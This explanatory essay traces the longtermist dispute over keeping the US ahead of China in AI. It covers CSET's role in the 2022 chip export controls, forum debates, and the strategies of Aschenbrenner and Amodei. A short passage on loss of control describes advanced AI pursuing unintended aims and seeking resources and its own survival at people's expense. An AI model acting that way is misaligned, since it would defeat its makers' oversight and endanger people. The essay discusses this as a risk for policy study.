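# Western AI Leadership and the Risk of Great-Power War: A Dispute Among Longtermists

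## Why longtermists care about both war and the lead in AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in advanced artificial intelligence. Many, often the same people, also count great-power war, meaning direct war between the strongest states, among the worst dangers to humanity's future. They worry most about a war between the United States and China. These two concerns conflict if the effort to stay ahead makes such a war more likely.

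Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at such work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

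The philosopher William MacAskill did much to establish the meaning of the word longtermism. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, discussed how to define the term, and in a later edit settled on the phrase "a key moral priority". He chose "a" deliberately, reserving the name strong longtermism for the bolder claim that the long-run future is *the* key priority. The milder view leaves plenty of room for concern about people alive now, so longtermists who hold it have all the ordinary reasons to dread a world war, as well as some that come from longtermism itself.

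Longtermists argue that people in the far future matter as much as people today, that there could be enormously many of them, and that what we do now can affect how their lives go. Future people also "get no say in our present-day decision-making", as MacAskill put it in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022). The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations.

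An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a world stuck permanently in a terrible condition. He does not count a new dark age, however miserable, if humanity eventually recovers from it. World War II was not an existential catastrophe by that standard, and a nuclear war that killed many more people might not be one either.

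Longtermists rank war so high largely because they treat it as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely. A direct existential risk, such as an asteroid or an engineered pandemic, could itself cause the catastrophe. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which can kill people in many ways, including lung cancer.

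Ord defined the idea more exactly in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He measured the risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if a century without great-power war were guaranteed, and roughly guessed that it would fall by a tenth. This puts a risk factor and a direct risk in the same units. Ord thought effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and among whom longtermism grew up) needed the reminder. They tended to admire people working on asteroids, a danger far below 1% a century, and to overlook people working to ease tension between China and America.

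Risk factors overlap, so their sizes on this measure need not add up to the total risk. The measure also covers more than fighting, because Ord expected the fall in risk to come from states cooperating more and building fewer weapons. A policy that worsens relations between great powers can therefore do harm on this measure even if no war follows.

### Three routes from conflict to catastrophe

The researcher Stephen Clare developed the idea in more detail in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), which describes three ways great-power conflict could lead to existential catastrophe.

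Tension between great powers can do harm even without war, because it makes states cooperate less and compete harder. Clare later gave examples in *Great power conflict*, a profile of the problem for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing such weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. With AI, the fear is that governments will neglect safety to move faster. Clare was unsure how large the effect is, and saw some benefits in rivalry. States that follow different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake, and fear of attack leads states to fund defences as well as weapons.

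Direct destruction is the more obvious route. A war fought with nuclear or biological weapons, or with something not yet invented, could kill everyone or damage civilisation beyond repair. Most wars stay small, but a few grow enormous. Across the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the data used by the 80,000 Hours profile, the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths and the mean was 334,000. Luck has played a part in keeping the nuclear powers out of such an enormous war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain under American depth charges ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. As Ord tells it, the launch needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on that submarine and refused. The same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and both sides sent up fighters. Even so, Clare considers a war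 that ends humanity outright extremely unlikely.

A war could also combine with another danger, for example by leaving survivors too weak to withstand the next pandemic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord was wary of such scenarios. Two unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance will both happen only one time in ten thousand, so the war would have to make the second disaster much more likely for the combined risk to be substantial. Clare also included in this category the chance that the victor of a war makes its rule permanent. The later profile expands this idea into the third route, in which war reshapes institutions and the balance of power. The Allied victory in 1945 preceded a wave of new democracies, but an authoritarian victor with modern surveillance tools could move countries away from democracy.

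This last possibility involves the same tradeoff as the dispute over AI. Clare suggested that, given the rise of fascism, more British and American military spending in the 1930s might have been good for the long run even if it made war more likely, because it would also have made Hitler's defeat more likely. Similarly, a state that disarms to calm its rivals makes war less likely, but it also makes the wrong side more likely to win if war comes.

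### Why it matters who builds advanced AI first

AI and war are hard to separate when the countries leading AI development are also nuclear-armed rivals. Outsiders have sometimes treated the two as competing for longtermists' attention. *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, a Scientific American opinion piece on MacAskill's work, criticized the movement for focusing too much on machines and too little on militarism.

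In the 2021 Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two frames for thinking about AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, so countries should coordinate and take their time. The "competition" frame focuses on who develops advanced AI first, since the leading government could make many decisions that shape everyone's future. Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition, partly because helping the good side win is more exciting than avoiding a shared mistake. He still put serious weight on both frames and saw that they can mix, since someone mainly concerned with caution may want haste now so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

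Three ideas account for most of the interest in who leads.

*Loss of control* means advanced AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. Rendall and colleagues explain that such a system could endanger people without being hostile, because more resources and a better chance of survival would help it achieve almost any aim, and people might be in the way. A longtermist who fears this wants the first developer to be careful and to have time to spare.

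*Authoritarian lock-in* occurs when AI keeps an oppressive regime in power for a very long time, perhaps permanently. Past dictators needed soldiers and informers, who could change sides, but AI that replaced them might not. Western writers usually have the Chinese government in mind, though Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, which some authors call a "decisive military advantage", is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Such a lead could arise suddenly if AI systems took over AI research and each generation built a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

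The form such an advantage would take is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could leave an enemy unable to retaliate, by finding its nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers or by providing a missile defence that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence. The mere possibility of losing the power to retaliate gives each side a reason to fear the other's success, whatever the other intends.

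### Three policies under one name

Talk of winning the AI race tends to cover three policies. *Racing* means speeding up AI development to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival. Better laboratories and richer companies give a country a general technological advantage, but the country is racing only if it speeds up to get there first. *Denying China chips* relies on export controls, which are government rules that bar or license the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to a country. For instance, the American rules of October 2022 stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end chips for AI and supercomputing, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. *State control* means a government takes over the frontier projects, the ones building the most capable systems, or sets up its own.

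The three policies are easily confused, but anyone can support one without the others. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, combined racing with a state project when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to" AGI. But a government can also encourage private companies, cut their regulation and still sell chips to the rival. The Trump administration has done something close to this, since it talks of winning the race but has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A person who wants everyone to go slower might favour chip controls, because a leader has less reason to hurry when the rival is short of chips. Another might want the state to run the frontier projects in order to restrain them. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky listed the choice between government and private development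 as a separate open question.

Even careful writers conflate the three. Rendall and colleagues take the looser chip rules as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That follows only if denying chips is part of racing, and a government could race while selling chips to everybody.

The difference also matters for peace, because each policy could alarm Beijing in a different way. Racing brings closer the day when one side might gain a lead the other cannot close. Chip controls involve Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A state project may look like a weapons programme from abroad.

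### The argument in four steps

The case against seeking the lead, put as simply as possible, goes like this:

1. Longtermists seek a lead in advanced AI for the United States and its allies in order to protect humanity's long-run future.
2. Seeking that lead may make great-power war more likely.
3. Great-power war endangers humanity's long-run future.
4. So seeking the lead may defeat the aim behind it.

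Few longtermists would reject any of these lines outright. They disagree about how much each one weighs.

Step 1 depends on how much protection a lead in AI would provide. If China is not racing, or if no country can control the AI it builds, a lead provides much less protection than its supporters hope.

The claim in step 2, that seeking the lead may make war more likely, raises the most questions, including whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI project, whether chip controls make war over Taiwan more likely, whether talk of a race starts one, and whether nationalising the AI companies would ease tensions or worsen them. Some policies might even make war less likely. If wars tend to break out when one power is overtaking another, a policy that delays the overtaking could help keep the peace.

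Step 3 rests on Clare's three routes and on how much of the century's existential risk they account for. The conclusion in step 4 depends on how much added war risk a lead would be worth. It also depends on whether the West could get the same protection with less risk of war, either by leading while deterring or reassuring its rival, or through an agreement whose terms each side can check.

Two old ideas from international relations explain why people expect a link between a lead in AI and war. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later.

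Two neighbours who do not quite trust each other can end up in a security dilemma, in which each one's precautions make the other feel less safe. After a burglary down the road, one puts up a camera that happens to cover the other's back door. The other puts up a camera too and buys a large dog, so the first builds a higher fence. Both sleep worse than before, though neither wanted a quarrel.

Suppose the two neighbours also disagree about who owns a strip of garden, and one learns that the other will inherit a fortune next year. A lawsuit would cost each of them more than the strip is worth. But the poorer neighbour could win today, and by next year the heir could afford much better lawyers. The heir promises to leave the boundary alone, and may well mean it, but nothing will enforce that promise once the money arrives. So the poorer neighbour sues now. Preventive war follows the same logic.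 A state cannot make others believe that it will keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it, which is known as a *commitment problem*.

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare puts a commitment problem at the core of US-China relations. China's economy has grown faster, so a bargain that seems fair today may look lopsided later. AI could quickly reverse these positions. If American companies came close to superintelligence, Beijing would have an incentive to act before it lost bargaining power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as Washington did in 1962, if the alternative were letting its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

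## What longtermists did on China policy, and how the dispute over it grew

Longtermists were working on American policy towards China several years before the current talk of racing to superintelligence. Most of that work was done at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank in Washington. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky helped found, now called Coefficient Giving. Critics charge that CSET steered the Biden administration into the October 2022 chip export controls, and so into a new cold war. Documents support part of that charge, and longtermists have argued among themselves about the rest.

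### Who paid for the work, and why

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start CSET in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced the launch the next month in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to over $100 million.

Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the think tank in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It also feared arms races, and crises in which a government strikes first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these dangers much worse, so officials needed better advice. Critics now accuse the think tank of helping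 to start an arms race, which the funder had hoped to make less likely.

CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency. He had also worked in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. But other founding staff came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, so it is more accurate to call CSET "longtermist-funded" than "longtermist".

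The people who worked on both AI risk and chips knew each other well. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) wrote *AI Policy Levers*, a survey of the American government's tools for shaping AI, for a centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much longtermist research began. The eight authors included Saif Khan, CSET's main writer on chips, and they thanked Matheny, Toner and Muehlhauser for comments.

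### What CSET advised

CSET was advising the government on export controls before its public launch. On 10 January 2019 it sent the Commerce Department official in charge of them a letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies (BIS-2018-0024)* (2019), which warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI. Keeping the lead was therefore one of CSET's aims from the start, whatever its funder thought about superiority.

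A year later, Flynn (2020) repeated the warning almost word for word in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* and assessed what a government might control. Flynn considered general AI software a hopeless target, because companies give it away online, but thought the machines that make advanced chips were a very good one. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94% of these machines. Photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, cost $116 million each, and a single firm made a few dozen a year. China would struggle to copy, steal or smuggle such equipment.

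Flynn advised against broad controls on chips, at least until controls on chipmaking machines were in place, because cutting off chips alone would push China to build its own industry. Flynn's example was the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used a Chinese design, and within a year and a half they had the fastest supercomputer in the world. Intel lost the income to a Chinese competitor, which also gained experience.

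Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, developed this into a full strategy. Khan argued that the United States and its allies should normally deny China the most advanced chip-making machines, along with key materials and software. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and the allies could withhold them for particular uses, such as military AI, nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance. Khan wanted ordinary commercial sales to continue, since the allies would have this leverage only while China depended on imported chips. Khan also advised Washington not to act alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

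CSET staff took these ideas to Congress. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, Matheny (2020) asked the House Budget Committee for controls on chip-making equipment, enforced jointly with allies. Most of that testimony was about immigration, research funding and computing power for small firms, and Matheny told the committee that "Imitating China is not a winning strategy." In *Microelectronics*, Hunt (2021) testified on chips to a House intelligence subcommittee.

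The arguments are the usual Washington ones about security and human rights. None of this reads like a call to race to AGI, and Flynn's brief does not mention human extinction. But the strategy was to keep China dependent on its rivals for a technology it considered vital, and Beijing could object to that without knowing anything about longtermism.

### How much did CSET shape the rules of October 2022?

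The rules followed CSET's advice on machines much more closely than its advice on chips. Their ban on high-end AI chips covered civilian buyers in China as well as the military, as CSIS explained. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) saw the rules as an attempt to settle an old debate in Washington over whether to damage China's capabilities now or keep leverage over it for later. CSET's writers had mostly favoured keeping leverage on chips. They had also wanted allies to join, but the administration acted without any other country's support, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023).

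The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because Flynn had objected to controlling chips *before* machines, and the new rules covered both. The government also had a practical reason to go further than Khan had advised. China deliberately blurs the line between its civilian and military organisations, which makes it hard to limit sales to peaceful users.

The strongest version of the charge against CSET came in May 2023, when the socialist magazine Jacobin published Jacob Davis's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. Davis argued that longtermists were key players in the decision, and pointed to the government posts CSET's people had held. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, became a CSET fellow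 in February 2022 and praised the rules after they came out.

Davis allowed that the policy might not be the direct product of longtermists but argued that it had at least their enthusiastic approval. By February 2024, Davis was making a stronger claim, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the rules "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

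The evidence that CSET alumni influenced the policy is stronger than the evidence that they directed it. They held relevant jobs and had published on the subject, so they probably had some influence. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) approved of the administration's controls, judging their scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. But Davis inferred direction from people's jobs and earlier writings, without showing who drafted which parts of the policy. Davis also cited Flynn's brief as another call for tighter chip controls and did not mention its advice against broad controls on AI chips.

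In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalls that the White House pushed to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored policy. So the pressure for broad rules came from the White House, where Khan worked, though Khan's published advice had been for narrower ones. Khan's views may have changed in office, or other people may have had more influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that worries about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's containment policy, which gives Davis some support.

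Washington also had its own reasons to restrict chips. The first Trump administration had already expanded chip controls on China, mostly by blacklisting companies such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and on which Matheny sat, recommended both joint and unilateral controls, MassPoint reports. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said America must seek "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that speech as the start of the new policy. Given that goal, the government might well have restricted chips without CSET. CSET's work probably mattered most in helping the government identify which machines to restrict, which would have been harder without it.

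### Longtermists argue about the rules

Clare, whose account of war as a risk factor appears above, wrote about the new rules on the Effective Altruism Forum within days. Clare was surprised at how little others had said about the rules' wider effects. Clare thought the rules might make war more likely by cutting trade ties, since each side would then have less to lose, or less likely by delaying the moment when China overtakes the United States. Clare did not know which effect was larger, and also worried about what the rules would do to cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

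Many of the arguments in the later dispute already appear in the comments under that post. One reader expected the rules to slow Chinese AI by a few years but also to reduce America's influence over Chinese safety standards to nothing, and thought they definitely made war more likely. The same reader would rather lose Taiwan than raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points. Another, who had taught at a Chinese university, thought Beijing would take the rules as a sign that it was in an arms race and invest even more.

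A third reader asked what evidence there was that China's government cared less about existential risk than America's. The first reader answered that OpenAI and DeepMind at least took the danger seriously, and that no major Chinese group seemed to. Someone then cited the principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published in 2019, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race". The principles are a good reason to distrust confident claims that nobody in China cares, though they don't show what the Chinese government would do.

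When the first Jacobin article reached the forum in 2023, the discussion drifted to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Davis had linked Schmidt to longtermism. Several people replied that Schmidt had never endorsed it and simply saw AI as a strategic weapon, like the atomic bomb. Others found this too convenient, arguing that if people who take up longtermist worries about AI keep doing harmful things, it hardly matters whether they accept the label. One participant noted that the case for calling Matheny a longtermist was much stronger. Matheny would have been a more useful example to discuss, since he had run CSET.

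In September of that year, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut criticized a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for saying that "China" was smuggling chips, buying chips just under the legal limit and building up its own industry. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, Sourbut (2023) pointed out that smugglers, companies and ministries had each done some of these things, and that Nvidia, an American company, had designed a chip to fit just under the limit. Sourbut argued that writing as if two countries were playing against each other hid this, and could help bring about the conflict it described.

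One reader thought Sourbut understated the role of governments, which had shaped the chip industry since its early days. The Center for AI Safety agreed that its wording was ambiguous, rewrote the newsletter paragraph to specify who had done what, and said that it avoided recommending a race with China. This was one of the few exchanges in the dispute that led to any change, though the change was small.

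### The quarrel of November 2024

The sharpest argument began when the congressional commission described above proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Larks (2024) posted the news to the forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. One user wrote that they had cried all day and added, "And we contributed to this." Others asked how. The user was thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose widely read essays urged America to win the race, but thought the groundwork had been laid before him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essays without the ideas and mentors of the AI safety community.

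In the thread that Larks had started, Karthik Tadepalli blamed chip controls. Tadepalli argued that export controls are a declaration of hostility, and that they also force the two economies apart, so that each side has less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. Tadepalli concluded that anyone who supports the controls must find an arms race acceptable. Habryka would not go that far, but had thought at the time that the work on export controls was bad, and still did. Habryka had also come to believe that future policy work by effective altruists might do net harm, partly from seeing people celebrate the controls as a triumph, but more because of the collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist causes.

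Tadepalli's last step does not follow. Someone might support chip controls because they believe a race is coming anyway, or because a chip shortage would slow one of the racers. The earlier steps are harder to dismiss, because they concern how Beijing sees the controls, which good motives in Washington do not change.

In another thread that month, one participant reported rumours that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, and gave them even odds of being true. A second participant instead remembered CSET as having a reputation for opposing escalation, and said its early research had debunked inflated fears about Chinese AI because its staff thought those fears made an arms race more likely. Toner had written a good deal along the same lines. The first participant replied that export controls were a central example of hawkishness. The second partly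 agreed, but said some supporters had liked the controls because they set China back without speeding America up.

These two accounts are compatible, since CSET could tell officials that China was further behind than they feared and also advise them to keep it behind. That assessment reduces the pressure to race, but the advice gives China a grievance. Longtermists who consider only one of these effects will misjudge what CSET did.

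Little connects any of this to the commission's proposal. One forum user searched its witness list for people close to effective altruism and found only two, both from CSET. On a quick reading, neither had clearly argued for or against an arms race.

The participants also disagreed about what their community believed. One recalled that "we need to beat China" was the mainstream view until just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Another said most people they had met thought racing for superintelligence was like monkeys fighting over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. A third suspected that people became hawkish after moving to Washington, where it is a disadvantage to believe both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it.

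This dispute rested on a disagreement about values. One participant thought an arms race would be a mistake even if there were only a 5% chance that AI is hard to control. Another answered that many hawks see a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government as about as bad as one that nobody controls. If they also think the chance of a Chinese-controlled superintelligence is above 5%, a 5% risk of losing control will not stop them from racing. Someone replied that the hawks' view was unreasonable, and that China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly enjoying it. This matters a great deal to longtermists because extinction would destroy all of the future's value, while a bad government may leave most of it intact.

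### From chip controls to "AGI realism"

By early 2025 criticism had shifted from chip controls to the outlook behind them. A student of international relations posted a long attack on "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence will decide military power and that America must therefore get there first. The student named Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as its leading advocates. Amodei had recently written that if China could not get millions of chips, the world might become "unipolar", with only America and its allies holding the best AI. The student was struck by how casually Amodei said this, since scholars have argued for decades about whether a world with one dominant power is peaceful. Other states tend to band together against such a power.

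The student also argued that better technology rarely settles wars. America had far better technology in Afghanistan and still lost, because most wars are limited and neither side uses everything it has. This is true, but it does little to answer the realists' main fear. The student conceded that technology would be critical in a total war, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might win quickly without much political will.

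The better part of the critique was about how a technology becomes a security issue. Governments and commentators choose what to treat as a threat, and they could single out particular dangers, such as military uses of AI or the free release of very capable models, instead of treating all AI progress as a threat. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Americans focused more on where it came from than on the fact that anyone could download it. The student did not reject export controls, and thought they could be combined with cooperation if the rhetoric around them were calmer.

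Meanwhile, some AI safety writers were helping to argue for a tighter race. In May 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the Trump administration's looser approach to chip exports, writing in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025) that if the government was going to put winning the race first, it should at least try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this bizarre, and an example of a mistake the safety community makes surprisingly often. The two were talking about different things. Pointing out that a policy fails by its own standards can be good tactics in Washington, but it leaves those standards unchallenged.

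A separate forum exchange addressed the disagreement over chips more directly. One writer thought the great drawback of export controls was that they damaged the prospects for an international agreement on AI. Another replied that controls look very good if there is no strong agreement, which is much more likely. If so, people who agree on what the controls do could still disagree on whether to support them, because they differ on how likely an agreement is.

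In 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, and forum users responded by sharing an essay that accused him of nationalism. Amodei had acknowledged that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI. The critic argued that how a government treats its own citizens is a separate question from whether it threatens other countries, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. The critic also said that Amodei had left out the security dilemma, and that by stressing the Chinese threat he was helping to create that threat.

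The distinction is fair, and Western writers often skip it. But it applies better to today's China than to a China with a decisive strategic advantage. A government that has shown little interest in ruling other countries might develop that interest once nobody could stop it.

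## The case for keeping the democracies ahead

Critics of "AGI realism" mostly targeted Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who express more worry in their essays than talk of winning a race suggests. Both accept that people could lose control of advanced AI and that a rushed contest with China could end in disaster. They want the democracies to lead partly because they fear those outcomes.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

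Aschenbrenner argued for keeping the democracies ahead in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can usually make up for it with other strengths. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would speed up research on every kind of weapon at once.

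Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was no larger, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring at least ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq.

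Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the country leading in AI to overcome those too, for instance with tiny drones that sabotage launchers and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Aschenbrenner warns that this power could bring authoritarian lock-in if a dictator held it, because robot soldiers and police that obeyed one leader perfectly would end coups and uprisings. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. He prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies leave room to notice and correct mistakes. This reasoning suits longtermism well, since a mistake that nobody can correct would burden every later generation.

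The lead also matters for safety. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of only two months, America would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear that China was about to do the same. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

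Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China to slow AI development would collapse because, like nuclear disarmament to zero, it would give each side too much to gain by cheating. In the 1980s, he argues, the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building some more. If both had cut to zero, a side that secretly built a few bombs could have dominated everyone. Similarly, a government that broke an AI treaty and got a few months ahead might win outright.

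Aschenbrenner wants America to negotiate with China from strength, once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its own military power.

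### The entente, and a milder version

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a related strategy, the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from them. It would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and would offer the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported its plan to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the most hostile ones would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than competing with a stronger opponent. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*, an attack on the idea.

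Amodei relies more than Aschenbrenner on winning over uncommitted countries, and he may need less military power. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a 2025 critique of racing, quotes his phrase "robust military superiority" alongside Aschenbrenner's talk of a decisive advantage. A coalition could be much stronger than China without being able to disarm it. But China could then refuse the bargain, and Amodei's plan would become a long effort to contain a nuclear-armed rival.

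The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds a practical argument that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that a coalition could pool its members' land, electricity, capital and supply chains.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is a gentler proposal for the United States and its allies to lead. It is modeled on Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. America was then ahead in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower used that position to make commitments about spreading the technology's benefits and reducing its dangers. Amodei mentions the same precedent, but O'Keefe emphasizes what the leader promises to do more than beating rivals.

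A leader that shares a powerful technology to win friends may also be sharing the means to make weapons, as the nuclear precedent shows. Canada and the United States supplied India with a research reactor and heavy water for peaceful use, and India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. AI could be easier to share safely, because the leader can offer medicines developed with it or a supervised online service without handing over the model itself.

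### How Amodei's position changed

By January 2026 Amodei was writing less about speed and more about holding China back. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. But he thought the democracies could gain time to build AI more carefully by denying China chips and chip-making machines. He added in a footnote that this would gain them a few years at most, after which China would make its own chips.

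In the January essay, Amodei also took the danger from democracies more seriously, ranking them second among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. He wanted an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. This partly answers the objection that an American winner might entrench itself just as a Chinese one might, but a full answer requires Congress to pass such limits before the government has the power to ignore them.

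Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. The larger change came in June, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail, and it now looked much like a military alliance. Members would share chips, AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The essay also called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models, and for government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks.

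That same month Anthropic asked for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. Under its conditions, leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei told Good Morning America (2026) that "we should be willing to at least try", but said he did not trust China to behave responsibly in a pause.

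In September Amodei went further. He called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), and argued in a new essay that the industry must slow itself. In the essay he also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. By December he would back a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China, and he warned against America delaying alone, Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubted that such a pause would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred other ways to slow AI, including national regulation,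 chip controls and limits on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

Within a year, Amodei went from calling a serious slowdown untenable to wanting one. He had also seen no way to get China to stop, but was now willing to try. His views on chips and on staying ahead did not change. The call for companies to slow down is consistent with the warning against an American delay only if the companies' delay is shorter than their lead.

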